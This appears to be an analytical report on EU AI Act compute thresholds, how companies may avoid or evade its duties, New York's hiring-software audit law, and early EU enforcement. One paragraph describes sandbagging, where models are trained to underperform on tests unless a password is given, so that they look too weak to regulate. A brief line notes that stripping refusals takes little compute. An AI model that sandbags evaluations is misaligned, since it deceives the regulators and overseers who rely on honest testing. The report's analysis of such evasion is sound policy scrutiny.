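Only one of the three main thresholds, 10^25 FLOP, is in the Act itself. The other two come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding but set out how the Commission will enforce the Act. The duties apply to a model's *provider*, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name.

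| Line | Consequence | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^23 FLOP, for a model that generates text or speech, or makes images or video from text | Probably a *general-purpose AI model* | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training content |
| More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumed to pose *systemic risk* | All of the above, plus notifying the Commission, testing the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and cybersecurity |
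| A modification that uses more than a third of the original model's compute | The modifier becomes a provider | Duties limited to the modification, or the full systemic-risk duties if the original model was in that class |

The line at 10^23 is only a guide. For many language models, a provider can estimate the compute as

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in its training. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the line. A model above the line still doesn't count as general-purpose if it can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech.

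The Act places a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will, which can be before training starts. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue unless the Commission agrees. The provider can't cite its safeguards in this argument, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce.

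The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that only one of the criteria the Commission must consider concerns compute. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power on ESM3, a protein-design model trained with only 10^24 FLOP.

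A company gains less than it might expect by keeping a model's training compute under 10^25 FLOP. On the Commission's reading, a model with high-impact capabilities belongs to the systemic-risk class whatever its compute, and its provider has the same duties as one above the threshold. But a provider below the threshold doesn't have to notify anyone, so the Commission would have to identify the model and show that it belongs in the class. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

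### What goes into the count

As a general rule, providers must count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. The guidelines give examples on both sides:

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| The main training run and fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private *synthetic data* (training material written by a model), including material the company throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
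| Training an older model whose weights the new model starts from | Training a larger model that the new model learns to imitate |
| | Failed experiments, and separate models that score the new model's answers during training |

If a provider develops a new version of a model from the same main training run, the Commission treats the two as one model, so releasing the new version doesn't restart the count of training compute.

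### Modifying someone else's model

Suppose a company fine-tunes a general-purpose model whose training took 6 × 10^24 FLOP. One third of that is 2 × 10^24. These invented figures compare two versions of the project:

| Compute for the fine-tune | Share of the original | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 32% | The company is not a provider |
| 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 35% | The company is a provider and must document its changes |

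The two fine-tunes are almost the same, so a company in this position might well stop training slightly early to stay below the threshold. This would spare it little work, because exceeding the threshold would only require it to document its own changes. The incentive is much stronger when the original model is in the systemic-risk class, because exceeding the threshold then brings the full set of duties.

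If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the guidelines instead set the threshold at one third of 10^25 FLOP for systemic-risk models and one third of 10^23 FLOP for others. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, this lowers the threshold from 2 × 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth as much. A company planning a large modification therefore has a good reason to ask how much compute the original model used.

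Very few companies are close to these thresholds. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At the chip speed and utilisation in the Commission's examples, a third of that compute would take about 3.9 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about a month on 5,000 chips. The Commission expected few modifications to qualify and called the rule "primarily forward-looking".

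A more serious problem is that small modifications can matter. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found that fine-tuning improved a language model's performance by a statistically significant 2% once it reached 14.4% of the original compute. They recommended that US rules count fine-tuning above 15%, less than half the Commission's one-third threshold. Changing a model's safety can take much less compute, since removing its refusals doesn't require teaching it anything new. The Commission could still hold the modifier responsible below one-third, because the threshold is only a guide to whether a modification has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines don't explain how to treat a company that makes two modifications, each using 20% of the original compute.

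### Enlarging and reusing models

Fine-tuning is one of four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identify as possible loopholes. Another is *model expansion*, in which a company adds parameters to an existing model and trains it further. In an invented example, a company trains a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, enlarges it and continues training with another 5 × 10^24. The Commission counts both stages, but the total is 9 × 10^24, so the Act doesn't presume systemic risk.

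Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that expansion saves 20% to 76% of training compute. If those savings apply to the whole of this example, an equally capable model built from scratch would have taken between 1.1 × 10^25 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the Act's threshold.

They use *model reuse* for methods in which a new model learns from an old one. The best known is *distillation*, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Before the guidelines came out, they complained that the Act did not make clear how to treat such methods. The Commission has since settled part of this by excluding the compute used to train the teacher from the student's total. A student that used 6 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore below the threshold even if its teacher used 5 × 10^25, although any compute the teacher used to write private training text for the student would be added to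 the student's total.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators allow for compute savings of up to about tenfold when a company reuses a model. With the full allowance, the student in this example would count as 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the Act's threshold. The allowance would make it much harder to use distillation to get around the Act, but it would also affect many ordinary models, because any student above 10^24 FLOP could cross the threshold, however little it had learned from its teacher. They also acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure these savings. A regulator would need better evidence before multiplying a company's count by ten.

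Companies already distil models for ordinary commercial reasons. An article by Epoch AI and writers for a Google DeepMind policy newsletter reports that Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger model, Behemoth. Behemoth is on Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but the smaller models are not. A company using the loophole would look the same from outside, but smaller models are also cheaper and faster to run, which is reason enough to make them.

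The fourth technique is to give the model more compute when people use it, for example by letting it reason for longer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute at this stage can usually replace about 99% of training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the Act's threshold doesn't cover this kind of compute. But every answer then costs more, so staying under the threshold this way would be expensive for a company with many users.

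### What companies have done so far

No notification, designation or disputed compute count appears to have become public. Some companies have probably notified the Commission privately, since it expected those already training models above the threshold to do so by August 16, 2025. But without a public decision, other companies can't see how strictly the Commission checks a count or what it accepts as an exception, so they have so far acted on how they expect the rule to be applied.

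Compliance professionals Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) write in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that businesses that build on other companies' models typically try to avoid becoming providers. In one of their two cases, an IT company sold chatbots based on GPT-4, customising them only with instructions and by letting them look things up in clients' documents. It concluded that it was not a provider of a general-purpose model, but kept technical documentation anyway. In the other, Unique AI, a Swiss company that serves banks and insurers, obtained a legal opinion that its usual arrangement made it a distributor, partly because it didn't alter the underlying models.

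Neither company did any training that would count towards the one-third threshold. They may have chosen instructions and document search partly to avoid the Act, but these methods are also cheaper than fine-tuning, and nothing in the article suggests that either company gave up a plan to fine-tune. The clearer change is in how the companies describe their role, and both descriptions seem to fit what they do.

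Other companies tried to change the rules. An unsigned lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, responded to the Commission's draft in 2025. Its requests had mixed results:

| Subject | Request | Final guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk line | Raise it to 10^26 FLOP | Still 10^25 |
| Synthetic data | Stop counting the compute used to generate it | Counted unless the data are public |
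| A model below 10^25 that a modification takes above it | Don't treat the modifier as a systemic-risk provider for this reason | No longer listed among the rules for modifiers |

The change on modifiers leaves an odd gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using 2 × 10^24 more. The resulting model has used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but the original company stayed under 10^25 and the modifier used only 22% of the original compute. Based on compute alone, neither has to notify the Commission. The lobbying paper reasonably argued that a small company could otherwise take on the heaviest duties by making a minor change, and might skip a safety improvement to avoid them.

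Other changes between the draft and the final text also favoured companies. Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI* reports that the draft set the threshold for general-purpose models at 10^22 FLOP. The draft also set the thresholds for modifiers at one third of 10^22 and one third of 10^25, whatever the size of the original model. Under the final version, a modifier who knows the original model's compute usually gets a higher threshold. Lobbying may have contributed to these changes, but the Commission gave its own reasons. It raised the general-purpose threshold because its examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profits. It made the modifier thresholds relative to the original model's compute because the same change takes more compute on a larger model.

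### Looking for bunching

If companies were training models to stay under the Act's main threshold of 10^25 FLOP, an unusually large number of models should fall just below it, like the drinks with slightly less than 5 grams of sugar. The public data are much too poor to show whether this is happening.

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It believes another 22 are below that threshold but can't be sure. Its list stops in mid-2025, before the duties applied, so the current number is probably much higher. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the following months.

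Epoch AI gives numerical estimates of training compute for 25 of the 33 models. Six of them are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the Act's threshold. This suggests that several companies were not trying hard to stay below it, though some trained their models before the Act was final. The list covers only models above the threshold, so it can't show whether there is a larger cluster just below.

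The estimates are also too imprecise. AI companies usually keep their compute secret, whereas drinks companies print the sugar content on the label. Epoch AI often has to infer compute from a model's test results, and when it tested this method on models with known compute, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP could easily be estimated at 4 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^25.

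The Commission accepts compute estimates that are accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement, so a company could honestly report 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that had used 1.17 × 10^25. Companies that want to avoid the duties might therefore bunch their estimates just below the threshold without changing how they train. The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, could check for this by requesting the documentation of models slightly below the threshold and recalculating their compute.

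A model can also fall below a compute threshold because its developer has learned to train more efficiently. The best evidence is in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, says the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the main training run.

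The EU has no threshold at 10^26 FLOP, but California's SB 53 does, and Anthropic is unlikely to have been limiting its training compute to stay below it. A company doing so would normally stop just short of the threshold, whereas many of these models were far below it. Anthropic has also been lobbying against its own interest in avoiding regulation. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that since June it had recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

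Lack of money is not a convincing explanation either. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that went to serving customers and running experiments, so the total doesn't show how much Anthropic could have spent on a single model, but the company could clearly have afforded larger training runs. The claim of superior efficiency makes Anthropic look good, though it came with a disclosure that competitors can use.

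McCandlish expects that a line at 10^25 FLOP would cover more Claude models than one at 10^26. If so, some Claude models fall between the two, which would put them above the EU's line. It is unclear whether any are below it.

### Whether to move the line

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly defend them as a way to decide which models to examine. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that regulators should use them to find potentially risky models, then use tests and risk assessments to decide what safeguards each one needs. Epoch AI adds that companies allocate compute before training, that others can audit it afterwards, and that the most capable models will probably continue to come from the largest compute budgets. Unlike a capability test, a compute threshold can be applied at the planning stage, before there is a model to test.

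The main objection to the thresholds is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o with less than 10% extra compute. o1 scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, up from 48% for GPT-4o. Giving a model tools such as web search can improve it further without adding training compute.

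Critics also doubt that officials can check companies' compute figures. Wouter Seinen, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, found it unclear how the Commission would audit a company's compute, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the existing thresholds rely on figures that companies report themselves. This matters most for models slightly below a threshold, because a company would find it much harder to hide a model that used ten times the threshold amount.

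Any fixed threshold will also go out of date. As companies spend more on training, the threshold covers models that are no longer near the frontier. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), projected that more than 200 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030. As training becomes more efficient, though, the threshold misses models at the frontier.

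Raising the threshold to 10^26, as the lobbying paper proposed, would address the first problem but make the second much worse. By Anthropic's figures, most of the Claude models of 2026 would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, including some of the most advanced. Keeping the threshold at 10^25 is safer, but more providers of ordinary models will then have to notify the Commission and argue that their models are exceptions. This should become easier over time, because the Commission judges "high-impact capabilities" against the most advanced models of the day.

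The Commission can change the threshold and add capability tests, but the Act contains no formula or timetable for doing so. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. The note gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which the Commission would need in order to deal with capable models below the threshold. Bertuzzi reports that by April the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The amendments in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, mainly concern other parts of the Act, such as the duties for high-risk systems.

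## Scope and risk classes in the EU AI Act, with New York's hiring law as a test

A company can calculate a model's training compute, and an official with the right documents can repeat the calculation. Most other classifications in the AI Act depend on what a product is for, how people use its output and which company is responsible for it. The company answers these questions first, and a regulator may never check the answers.

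The Act's heaviest duties for lawful products apply only to *high-risk systems*. Many of these are systems for uses that the Act lists as sensitive, including hiring, education and some credit scoring. Their providers will have to manage risks, keep logs and technical documentation, and arrange human oversight. These duties start in December 2027, so any response by companies now comes before they apply. New York City has regulated hiring software since 2023 under a law that, like the Act, leaves companies to decide whether it applies to them, so there is some evidence of how they make that decision.

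### How companies classify themselves

A company can reduce its duties at several points:

| Question | Answer that lightens the company's duties |
|---|---|
| Is the product an "AI system"? | No, it is ordinary software |
| Does the product reach the EU? | No, nobody there uses the system or its output |
| What is the company's role? | *Deployer*, an organisation that uses a system in its work, rather than provider |
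| Is the intended use on the sensitive list? | No, the product is for general use |
| Does the exemption in Article 6(3) apply? | Yes, the system poses no significant risk |

Companies must first work out whether their product is an AI system, which can be hard. According to Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by a law firm that advises AI providers, a product built on a large language model almost certainly is one. Providers of older kinds of data analysis software are much less sure. The Commission's guidelines exclude "basic data processing" and "simple prediction systems", but they don't make clear when more advanced statistics becomes AI.

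Companies also have to decide where a system ends. A recruitment platform might combine a language model, a database and some fixed rules. If the provider counts only the language model as the system, it has less to document than if it counts the whole platform. In draft guidelines, the Commission proposes to assess such combinations as a whole when deciding whether they are high-risk. Slaughter and May point out that this doesn't settle where one system stops and another begins.

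A system whose use is on the sensitive list is exempt from the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. For example, it might perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person to assess. A program that removes duplicate job applications would probably qualify, but one that scores applicants on their suitability probably would not, because systems that profile people are never exempt.

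The provider decides whether Article 6(3) applies, but must write down its reasoning before putting the system on the market. Officials can later ask for that document. A company that concludes its product isn't an AI system, which would put it outside the Act entirely, doesn't have to record why.

Cost is one reason for companies to try to avoid the Act's requirements. Yew and colleagues cite an estimate that the Act will raise the development costs of the AI projects it affects by up to 17%. Another reason is the "high-risk" label. Slaughter and May report that many organisations doubt they can sell a product described that way, even if they have invested heavily in making it safe.

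### Avoision aimed at scope, exemptions and categories

Yew and colleagues sort the avoision that companies might attempt under the Act into three kinds. A company can try to stay outside the Act's scope, fit into one of its exemptions, or accept that the Act applies but move into a category with lighter duties. These are hypotheses, supported mostly by analogies from other areas of law. No court had interpreted the Act when Yew and colleagues wrote, and they accept that some of the strategies may not work.

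Yew and colleagues' main example for scope is a nominal human reviewer. Suppose a company sells software that recommends which job applicants to reject. It adds a step in which an employee confirms each recommendation, then argues that the software only gives advice and has no real autonomy. But people tend to rely too much on AI advice, so the employee may approve the software's mistakes. As a precedent, Yew and colleagues describe how some seed producers responded to EU rules on genetically modified crops by altering plants with radiation and chemicals instead, which gave them similar crops that the rules did not cover.

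The argument about autonomy looks weak, because the Act's definition includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy" and lists recommendations among their outputs. A human reviewer could help a company more under Article 6(3), where the system's influence on a decision matters. Hiring software that profiles applicants would still be high-risk, but a provider of software that doesn't profile them might have a reasonable case that it isn't.

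Yew and colleagues describe *open-washing*, in which a company uses an open licence to gain an exemption without giving other developers much they can use. The Act spares providers of openly licensed general-purpose models some duties if they publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. A company could publish all of this for a model that runs only on expensive hardware few of its competitors own. It would meet the exemption's written conditions but do little for the research and innovation the exemption is meant to encourage.

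The gain would be modest, though. The provider would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content, and the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. High-risk systems can't use the Act's separate exemption for open-source systems either. Few companies would give away a valuable model just to save on paperwork, so the exemption is more likely to attract companies that already had business reasons to publish. (The Act's exemption for research raises similar problems.)

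In the example for categories, a system designed to mark students' work would normally be high-risk. If its provider presents it as a general-purpose model that is also useful in schools, it might face only the lighter duties for such models. Yew and colleagues note that companies already offer schools products they describe as general-purpose. This is weak evidence of avoision, since many of these products do have other uses.

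Changing how a system is described may not change its risk class. Under the Act, the class depends on the system's intended purpose, including what the provider says in its sales material, so a company that advertises automatic marking to schools would struggle to deny that marking is one of its system's purposes. The Commission's draft guidelines also discuss the limits of relying on terms of use.

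The duties could also fall on the school. A deployer takes over the provider's role if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. Slaughter and May call this the "accidental provider" problem. It is unclear whether merely using a general assistant to mark exams would count as such a change. If it did, the school would be responsible for documenting a system it did not build and might not be able to inspect. A provider therefore has a reason to define its product's purpose narrowly and leave the sensitive uses to its customers. Yew and colleagues see a precedent in EU data protection law, under which Microsoft argued that schools, not Microsoft, were responsible for informing students about their data.

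Some of the proposed strategies are closer to evasion. Researchers have trained language models to do worse on a test unless the prompt contains a password. A company could use this technique, called *sandbagging*, to make a model look too weak to pose systemic risk. Yew and colleagues compare it to Volkswagen's "defeat devices", which reduced a car's emissions only during testing. A regulator that found such a password would be unlikely to accept that the company had followed the letter of the law.

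### What companies have done so far

The evidence from 2026 is mostly about confusion and caution. Slaughter and May describe companies struggling to apply the definitions but give no figures on how many have reclassified their products. They expect some providers outside Europe to add strict terms of use or technical limits, because the Act can apply when a system's output ends up in the EU. A single AI-generated post shared in the EU could in principle make the Act apply, although the Commission says that incidental or unforeseeable use should not trigger the duties on its own.

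Slaughter and May also think that providers could delay features or whole products in Europe, as has happened under other EU rules. Such delays would count as withdrawal, but this is a prediction, and they name no product that a company has held back because of the Act.

The clearest change concerns a different duty. Since August 2, 2026, providers of systems that generate content have had to mark it in a way that machines can detect. Anthropic responded by adding watermarks to text from its models worldwide, and linked the decision to the Act. The watermark seems to work by slightly influencing which words the model chooses. Anthropic may have applied it everywhere for convenience, since running separate versions of a model for different regions takes a lot of computing power.

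Anthropic was adapting to the rule, but the result may not fully serve the rule's purpose. Critics worry that a watermark could make a person's lightly edited text look like AI writing, though Anthropic has tried to reassure them. The Commission has exempted texts of 200 tokens or fewer. The law firm Slaughter and May finds no obvious basis in the Act for some of the Commission's exceptions, so the Commission appears to be revising the rule through its official interpretation.

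The high-risk duties have changed more. They were due to apply to the listed uses in August 2026, but amendments that came into force six days before the deadline postponed them by 16 months. Legislators had a good reason to revise the rules. The Commission had published its draft guidelines only weeks before the original deadline, and the technical standards meant to help companies comply still didn't exist by September.

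The delay rewarded companies that had waited. A provider that had spent heavily on compliance by early 2026 gained no legal protection from it for another 16 months, while a less careful competitor had not spent the money. Companies that expect another postponement now have a reason to prepare slowly, and if many are unready in late 2027, that will be an argument for more time. The new date is at least fixed, since legislators rejected a proposal to make it depend on when the standards and guidance were ready.

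Some companies have also tried to influence how lawmakers define the scope of new rules. Yew and colleagues report that Workday, whose recruitment software employers use, has proposed policies that would cover AI only if it is a "controlling" factor in a consequential decision. An employer could then argue that a person who confirms the software's recommendations controls the decision. New York City's hiring law has a similar test.

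### New York's Local Law 144

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, or DCWP, has enforced Local Law 144 since July 5, 2023. The law bans employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" in the city unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias and applicants have received notice. Employers must repeat the audit every year and post a summary online. A violation costs $500 to $1,500 a day.

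The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

New York's hiring law applies only to software used to "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement. Under the rules of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), this means that the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

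Suppose two employers use the same software to choose among people they have interviewed. One gives the software's score 40% of the weight, the interview 35% and experience 25%. The other gives the score 35%, the interview 40% and experience 25%. Job applicants can't see either set of weights. The first employer needs an audit, but the second doesn't, provided it never uses the score to overrule other conclusions.

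### What 391 employers posted

In October and November 2023, 155 students from Cornell University searched employers' websites and job listings as if they were applying for work. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports what they found, after the researchers had checked the results and contacted the employers:

| Employers | Checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
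|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or restaurants. It probably also overstates how common audits were, because the researchers deliberately included employers they had already found in a pilot study. That study had found 14 employers with audits. If all 14 were on the list of 511 employers from which the researchers randomly drew the final sample of 391, we would expect about 11 of them to be in that sample.

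It is tempting to conclude that 95% of employers broke the law, but the study can't show this. The researchers use the term *null compliance* for cases in which outsiders can't tell whether a missing document is a violation. They give seven possible explanations, with very different legal consequences:

| Why a search might find nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such software | No |
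| It uses the software but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law applies |
| It has decided that the law doesn't apply | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the software in the meantime |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if the law applies |
| It sends notices by email or post | Not by doing that, but it must still post the audit |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly |

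Employers' answers support the third explanation. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it had withdrawn such software from hiring for jobs in New York City but still used it elsewhere. The 26 are a small, self-selected group, and the researchers could not check their answers.

The published audits also had surprisingly good results, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The Cornell researchers also knew of an employer that had taken down an audit with low ratios for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the software.

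This suggests that employers publish good results and hide bad ones, but the figures conflict less than they seem to. A tool falls short if even one of its ratios is low, and the 386 ratios came from only 13 different reports. The nine low ratios could all be in one report or spread across nine. The auditors' statements are therefore better evidence of hidden results than the ratios are.

Employers have a reason to hide bad results, because rejected applicants or federal officials could use them in a discrimination case. The city's penalty is a weaker threat. At $1,500 a day, a single violation could cost $547,500 a year, but an employer that put the chance of paying this at 1% would expect to lose only about $5,500. Publishing the results would avoid that small expected loss but could lead to a larger claim.

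### The comptroller's audit and later changes

The New York State Comptroller examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", as reported in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP relied mainly on complaints but received only two in that time, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

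DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that these violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that advises employers on such audits.

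The 17 violations don't show how common violations are in general, because DCWP chose companies already known to have published audits. But these companies had made some visible effort to comply, so it is worrying that DCWP missed so much. Employers probably also learned from its reviews that a poor audit was unlikely to get them into trouble.

DCWP answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. But a complaint-based system would produce hardly any evidence even if most employers were breaking the law, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain. DCWP fully accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits, but it declined to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

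New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. A bill introduced in May would create an office to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had described an "education-first approach" in testimony to the council, but its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has a reputation for aggressive enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and that algorithmic decisions are one of its priorities. Pricing and subscriptions have also been among Levine's main concerns. The law firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use, which is an early sign of adaptation to expected enforcement.

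### Confusion, cost or gaming

Compliance in New York may have been low partly because many employers were honestly unsure whether the law applied, so it isn't necessarily evidence that they were gaming the law. The test for whether it applies combines technical details with office procedures, and the law doesn't specify whether an employer commits one violation per tool, per job or per applicant. Most employers rent their software, so they and their auditors may not have access to the data needed for an audit. One employer published an audit along with a long explanation of why it believed the law didn't apply, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide.

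This explanation probably accounts for much of the silence, especially in the law's first months, but not for employers that bought an audit and then withheld it. According to the auditors, the law applied to some of these employers' tools. If so, withholding those audits was evasion rather than avoision. Nobody knows how many employers did this.

It is harder to judge employers that gave software less weight so that the law would no longer apply. *Null Compliance* acknowledges that giving software less weight could be good, since an employer that relies less on a biased tool may treat applicants more fairly. But it would be avoision if the employer changed its written procedure and kept making the same decisions.

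An investigator with access to hiring records could tell whether human review is real or a formality. Suppose recruiters followed the software's recommendation 97% of the time before the change. If they still follow it 96% of the time, the review is a formality. If the figure has dropped to 75%, people are probably making more of the decisions themselves.

New York's experience is a warning for the EU, but the AI Act has some advantages over the city's law. It puts most high-risk duties on the provider, which usually knows far more about a system than the employer that rents it. Providers that use Article 6(3) to classify a system as not high-risk will also have to document their reasons, which officials can then examine. These advantages disappear if a company decides that its product isn't an AI system and nobody questions the decision. Vague definitions make honest mistakes more likely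 and make it easier to present a deliberate choice as a mistake.

### Proposed remedies

Yew and colleagues recommend that EU lawmakers state clearly that adding a human reviewer or a layer of ordinary software doesn't take an AI system out of the Act's scope. The Commission's draft guidelines on split designs partly address this, but only for deciding whether a system is high-risk. Yew and colleagues also want technical standards to specify what a company must release to qualify for the open-source exemption. They suggest that the EU consider requiring independent risk assessments, which would leave companies less room to assess themselves. Assessors would need access and expertise, though, and New York's audits show that hiring an outside auditor doesn't guarantee a good audit.

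*Null Compliance* proposes a simpler test of scope for hiring laws. A law could apply to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Both employers in the example with different weights would then need an audit. This would remove the easiest way to avoid an audit, but also the incentive to rely less on the software. Employers that barely use a score would have to pay for an audit too.

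The researchers also recommend a central public collection of audits in a standard format and a minimum impact ratio. The collection would make audits much easier to find, but wouldn't persuade employers to publish damaging ones. A minimum ratio would give employers a reason to fix or replace a biased tool, although some might choose data that put their ratio just above the minimum.

Legislators could deal with null compliance more directly by requiring every employer above a certain size to publish a short statement. The employer would have to say that it uses no such software, that it has an audit, or why it considers its software outside the law. Some employers already post statements that they don't use these tools. If statements were mandatory, failing to publish one would itself be a violation, and officials could check the least convincing explanations.

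## The first EU enforcement requests and the research exemption

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Within the month it had sent information requests to more than 30 companies, whereas New York City's regulator had mostly waited for complaints about hiring software. The AI Office has not decided a case yet. OpenAI and Anthropic will probably be the first to face formal proceedings, over events that some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover.

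### From requests to planned proceedings

The duties had already applied for a year, as Tech Policy Press notes, but the Commission could not punish a breach. It can now demand documents, examine models, order a company to reduce risks and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU. These powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever it is based. The Commission can fine a company just for refusing to answer a request, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

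In March 2026, an AI Office official said that smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant to share information, even through the training-data summary the Act requires (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). IAPP reported that, before August, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model but Anthropic had not done the same for Claude Mythos. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would ensure access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began.

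The August requests went to companies in the US, Europe and Asia. They asked about safety, security and training (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, later told a panel of scientific advisers that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Every company can learn from her remarks what the Commission is worried about before it has decided anything.

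On October 14, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the story, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

It is unclear whether these requests were new. In a speech that day, Virkkunen said the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, but did not name any companies. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes the August requests as covering the same topics. The Commission has since confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests and replied.

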